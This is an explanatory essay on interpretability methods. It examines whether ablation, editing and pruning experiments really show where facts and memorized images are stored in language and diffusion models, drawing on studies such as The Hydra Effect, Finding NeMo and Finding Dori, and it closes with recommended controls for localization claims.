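Redundancy makes removal experiments miss parts that matter. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with dropout, which encourages a network to keep spare copies of what it stores. Training accuracy hardly fell until they had removed as large a share of the units as dropout had switched off during training. Accuracy then fell quickly in networks trained on random labels. Someone who removed only a few units would have concluded that the memorized labels did not depend on any of them.

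Language models also adjust to a removal while they are running. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated each layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. They then compared the layer's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the score of the model's chosen token, with its total effect, which is how far that score falls when the layer is ablated and later layers can respond.

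For most prompts and layers, removing a layer lowered the score by less than the layer had been directly adding to it. We would expect the drop to be at least as large as that contribution, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that use its output. Instead, later layers made up for part of the loss. This effect was strongest when a middle layer was removed, where they made up about 70% of it. If a middle layer had been adding 10 points to the score for "baseball", removing it would lower the score by only about 3.

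When the researchers removed an attention layer, a later one could contribute more than before, as layer 20 did after they removed layer 18. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading token's score, also lowered it less. Dropout can't have caused these changes, because this model was trained without it.

The second reaction may be the loss of a routine correction rather than a repair. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, layers partly cancel what the previous layer added, even when nothing has been removed. If a layer adds 10 points to the score and the next layer routinely takes away 4 in response, removing the first layer also stops the correction, so the score falls by 6 instead of 10.

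Some of the reaction looks like compensation. When Patrawala and colleagues subtracted a layer's contribution from the input to the next layer, the next layer's output pointed in the direction of the missing contribution, most clearly in the early layers. They caution that such a large change puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that this effect may have a different cause from the everyday corrections.

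So a small effect is poor evidence that the removed part does not matter. McGrath and colleagues suggest that a network is more likely to withstand the loss of its more important parts. Compensation can also make a removal look more specific than it is. If the network still reproduces other passages because later layers compensated, the removed neurons may have contributed to those passages too. McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers and tested factual recall, so the size of the effect may be quite different for single neurons and memorized passages.

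### What to put in place of the missing part

The value that replaces a neuron's output can change the result of an ablation. Suppose a neuron outputs about 5 on every input. Its output conveys almost nothing about the input, but the next layer was trained with that 5 present, so setting it to zero could disrupt all the later layers. The experimenter would conclude that the network needs the neuron, even though replacing its output with a constant 5 would have changed little.

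Replacing the output with its average over many inputs would solve the problem in this example, but it doesn't always work better. On CIFAR-10, Morcos and colleagues found that setting channels to their average did significantly more damage than setting them to zero. Perhaps many channels output zero on most images, which would make zero a more typical value than the average.

A third option is to use the neuron's output on a different input, as McGrath and colleagues did. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared all three options in the language model Qwen2.5-32B. In every domain it tested, removing the neurons associated with that domain lowered accuracy more than removing neurons associated with other domains, whichever value replaced them. The pattern is therefore unlikely to have come from an unnatural replacement value. Accuracy dropped most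 with outputs borrowed from another input, because these withhold the original information and also supply misleading information that pushes the model towards a wrong answer. The size of a drop therefore can't be compared across methods, even when the ranking of the neurons can.

### Does a successful edit confirm the location?

If editing a few layers changes one fact and leaves the rest alone, the fact can be changed from those layers, but the same edit might also have worked elsewhere. Researchers often take this kind of result as evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that this reasoning fails in language models, because the place where researchers trace a fact doesn't predict where editing it works best.

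*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) compared edits to randomly chosen attention heads with edits to a set of heads that seemed to control whether a language model answers truthfully. With an earlier and cruder editing method, those heads had looked very different from a random selection. When the researchers searched for the best possible edit at each location, editing 16 random heads often worked just as well as editing the chosen ones. The apparent difference had come from a poor edit and a poor choice of measure.

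Random controls can be misleading. A random set may do badly because the behaviour isn't located there, or because the researchers used an intervention that happens to suit their chosen set.

Localization can make training more efficient even when it is weak evidence of where a capability is stored. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) trained AI agents on people's corrections of their mistakes, either in all layers or only in the layers that an analysis had linked to the mistakes. For a Qwen model, the local version changed 3.3 million weights instead of 15 million. It reduced the need for human intervention almost as much, and it did less harm to the agent's tendency to ask reasonable questions. Results varied across five model families, and the paper gives no general rule for when localization helps.

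### A few neurons behind a memorized image

Researchers have tested the argument most fully on text-to-image diffusion models. Such a model starts with random noise and removes some of it at each step until an image is left. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers, the text embedding, which guides every step. Different starting noise normally gives different images, but for some prompts Stable Diffusion v1.4 produces a near copy of the same training image every time.

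Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, took 500 such prompts and searched for the neurons responsible. They looked in the layers that bring information from the prompt into the image, specifically the value layers of cross-attention. For each prompt, their method, NeMo, works as follows:

1. Run the first denoising step from several different noise patterns and measure how similar the results are. High similarity is a sign of memorization.
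2. Switch off the neurons that respond to this prompt far more strongly or weakly than they do to ordinary prompts. Lower the threshold, and add each layer's most active neurons, until the similarity falls to a normal level.
3. Switch the neurons back on, first a layer at a time and then one by one. Keep a neuron off only if turning it on brings the memorization back.

The third step identifies redundant neurons that removing one neuron at a time would miss. If either of two neurons is enough to trigger the image, removing one changes nothing, so both look unimportant. In the third step, turning either one back on would restore the image, so both would stay on the list. Without this step, the typical list was more than six times as long.

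For images that the model copies exactly, NeMo found a median of four neurons. Five or fewer were enough for two-thirds of these images, and a single neuron was enough for 28 prompts. Switching off these neurons lowered the typical similarity between the generated image and the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, where 1 is a perfect match. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80. With the identified neurons off, the generated images still matched their prompts about as well as before, and switching off up to 750 identified neurons made little difference to image quality on other prompts.

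All three premises hold here, and the random control is good. The evidence for exclusivity is weaker because some neurons were used for many memorized images. Two neurons in the first value layer, one associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers, accounted for 17% of the exactly copied prompts. Some neurons in GPT-2 XL were similarly used for many memorized addresses.

Hintersdorf and colleagues wrote that the neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the network, such as the convolutional layers, carry it out. If so, the neurons are necessary for getting from the prompt to the image, but the image itself may be stored elsewhere in the network. Yet the paper also describes the memorization as located in single neurons.

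### Recovering the images after pruning

Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) then tested the stronger reading in *Finding Dori*, a study that included all five of those researchers. They pruned the model and tried to bring the images back without changing any weights. They started with the embedding of the original prompt and adjusted its numbers directly, in 50 small steps, to make the pruned model produce the memorized image. The resulting embedding does not have to correspond to any text a person could type.

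They tested NeMo and a second method, Wanda, which removes 1% of the weights in certain feed-forward layers. Wanda chooses which weights to remove by multiplying the size of each weight by the strength of its input. The table shows the percentage of images that the model reproduced closely in at least one of ten attempts.

| Model and images | Original prompt | Adjusted embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, after NeMo | 20 | 99 |
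| Stable Diffusion v1.4, after Wanda | 0 | 72 |
| Stable Diffusion v2.0, after NeMo | 6 | 100 |
| Stable Diffusion v2.0, after Wanda | 0 | 53 |
| Images the model had not memorized | 0 | 0 |

The last row is essential because an embedding contains enough numbers that a long search could make a model draw almost any picture. The image would then come from the search, not the weights. For images the model had not memorized, 50 search steps produced similar content but no close copies (another figure in the paper gives a rate of 2%). Reliably reproducing an arbitrary image took more than 500 steps. After NeMo, a single step brought back 73% of the memorized images.

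So most of the images were still in the pruned models. NeMo had stopped one prompt from producing an image, but other inputs could still produce it. Pruning 10% of the weights with Wanda removed the images but badly damaged the model's ability to generate others. After NeMo was repeated on the newly found embeddings, further embeddings could still produce the images.

The search needs a copy of the memorized image as its target, so it can test whether the weights contain that image, but a stranger could not use it to discover private pictures. An existing attack, designed to recover concepts supposedly removed from a model, failed on the pruned models.

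### Is the image anywhere in particular?

Kowalczuk and colleagues go further and conclude that memorization in these models isn't local at all. They give three arguments, some stronger than others.

Researchers first searched for embeddings that produce a memorized image. Starting from 100 random points, they found 100 that all produced the same one, and these were even more spread out than the starting points. The image therefore has no single trigger, but it could still be stored in a small part of the weights, because different embeddings can produce it through the same weights.

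Next, they compared the network's activations. The 100 embeddings for one memorized image produced activations that differed from each other about as much as those for 100 prompts belonging to different memorized images, and slightly less in the layers that Wanda prunes. If the routes met in one small part of the network, we might expect more similar activations there. But the comparison covers only the first denoising step and adds up every difference in a layer, including differences unrelated to the image, so it could easily miss a small signal shared by all 100 embeddings.

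The third argument is the most damaging to NeMo and Wanda. The researchers ran each method on different embeddings for the same image and measured the overlap, which is the share of weights selected in either run that were selected in both. For Wanda, the overlap was below 0.6 in most layers. For NeMo, it was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 in the others, but these figures are inflated because a layer where NeMo selects nothing counts as perfect agreement. The overlap was roughly the same for prompts that trigger different images. If a method had found where an image is stored, its selections should overlap more for two embeddings of that image than for prompts that trigger different images.

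The two methods' results also differed. NeMo selected neurons in four of the seven layers examined, and Wanda selected weights in all seven. This difference is weaker evidence, because NeMo selects only from cross-attention and Wanda only from feed-forward layers, so they could not have selected the same weights.

These results show that neither method reliably locates the image in the network, but some other small part of the network might still hold it. The different routes to the image could still pass through a shared part of the convolutional layers. Hintersdorf and colleagues switched off neurons in those layers and the copying continued, but redundancy could also explain that result.

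Kowalczuk and colleagues also support their conclusion with a remedy. They trained all the model's weights to produce a different but related image whenever an adjusted embedding asked for the memorized one. After five passes through the data, further searches recovered only 2% of the images, and image quality was slightly better than before. This removal is much more convincing than pruning, but changing every weight would work wherever the image was stored, so its success doesn't show the location. LoRA, a form of training that uses less compute by adding small matrices to the existing weights, failed to remove the images, which is more relevant to where they are stored.

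By contrast, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) claim in *Unconsciously Forget* that a small part of FLUX, a newer image generator, is responsible for copyrighted content. They trained on-off switches to remove as much of the model as possible while preserving its output on 256 prompts with no copyrighted material. At a medium setting, GPT-4o detected copyrighted content in 10.2% of images of comic characters, down from 42.6%, and a standard measure of image quality barely changed.

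This conflicts with the recovered images less than it seems to. The prompts were ordinary text, and ordinary prompts had also stopped producing the images after NeMo and Wanda, even though the images were still in the weights. Drawing a recognizable superhero is a broader ability than copying one picture. And because the method keeps whatever the 256 prompts need, it may remove other things they don't use.

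### Controls for a claim about location

Researchers who want to conclude that a memory or an ability is located in certain parts should do the following:

- **Match the random set.** Take it from the same layers, with similar activity and weight sizes, and report general performance after both removals.
- **Match the examples.** Compare memorized examples with others that have the same margin, so that fragility can't explain the difference.
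- **Look for the reverse pattern.** Find a second set whose removal damages the other behaviour first.
- **Test the neighbours.** Measure other memorized examples of the same kind, as well as rare abilities that an average would hide.
- **Vary the replacement.** Repeat the removal with zeros, averages and outputs from other inputs.
- **Allow for compensation.** Remove parts in combination as well as singly, and check whether later layers change their contribution.
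- **Try to bring the behaviour back.** Use different prompts, adjusted embeddings or brief retraining, and run the same attempt on material that the network never memorized.
- **Start with a known answer.** Check that the method can find a memory that the researchers put in a place of their own choosing.
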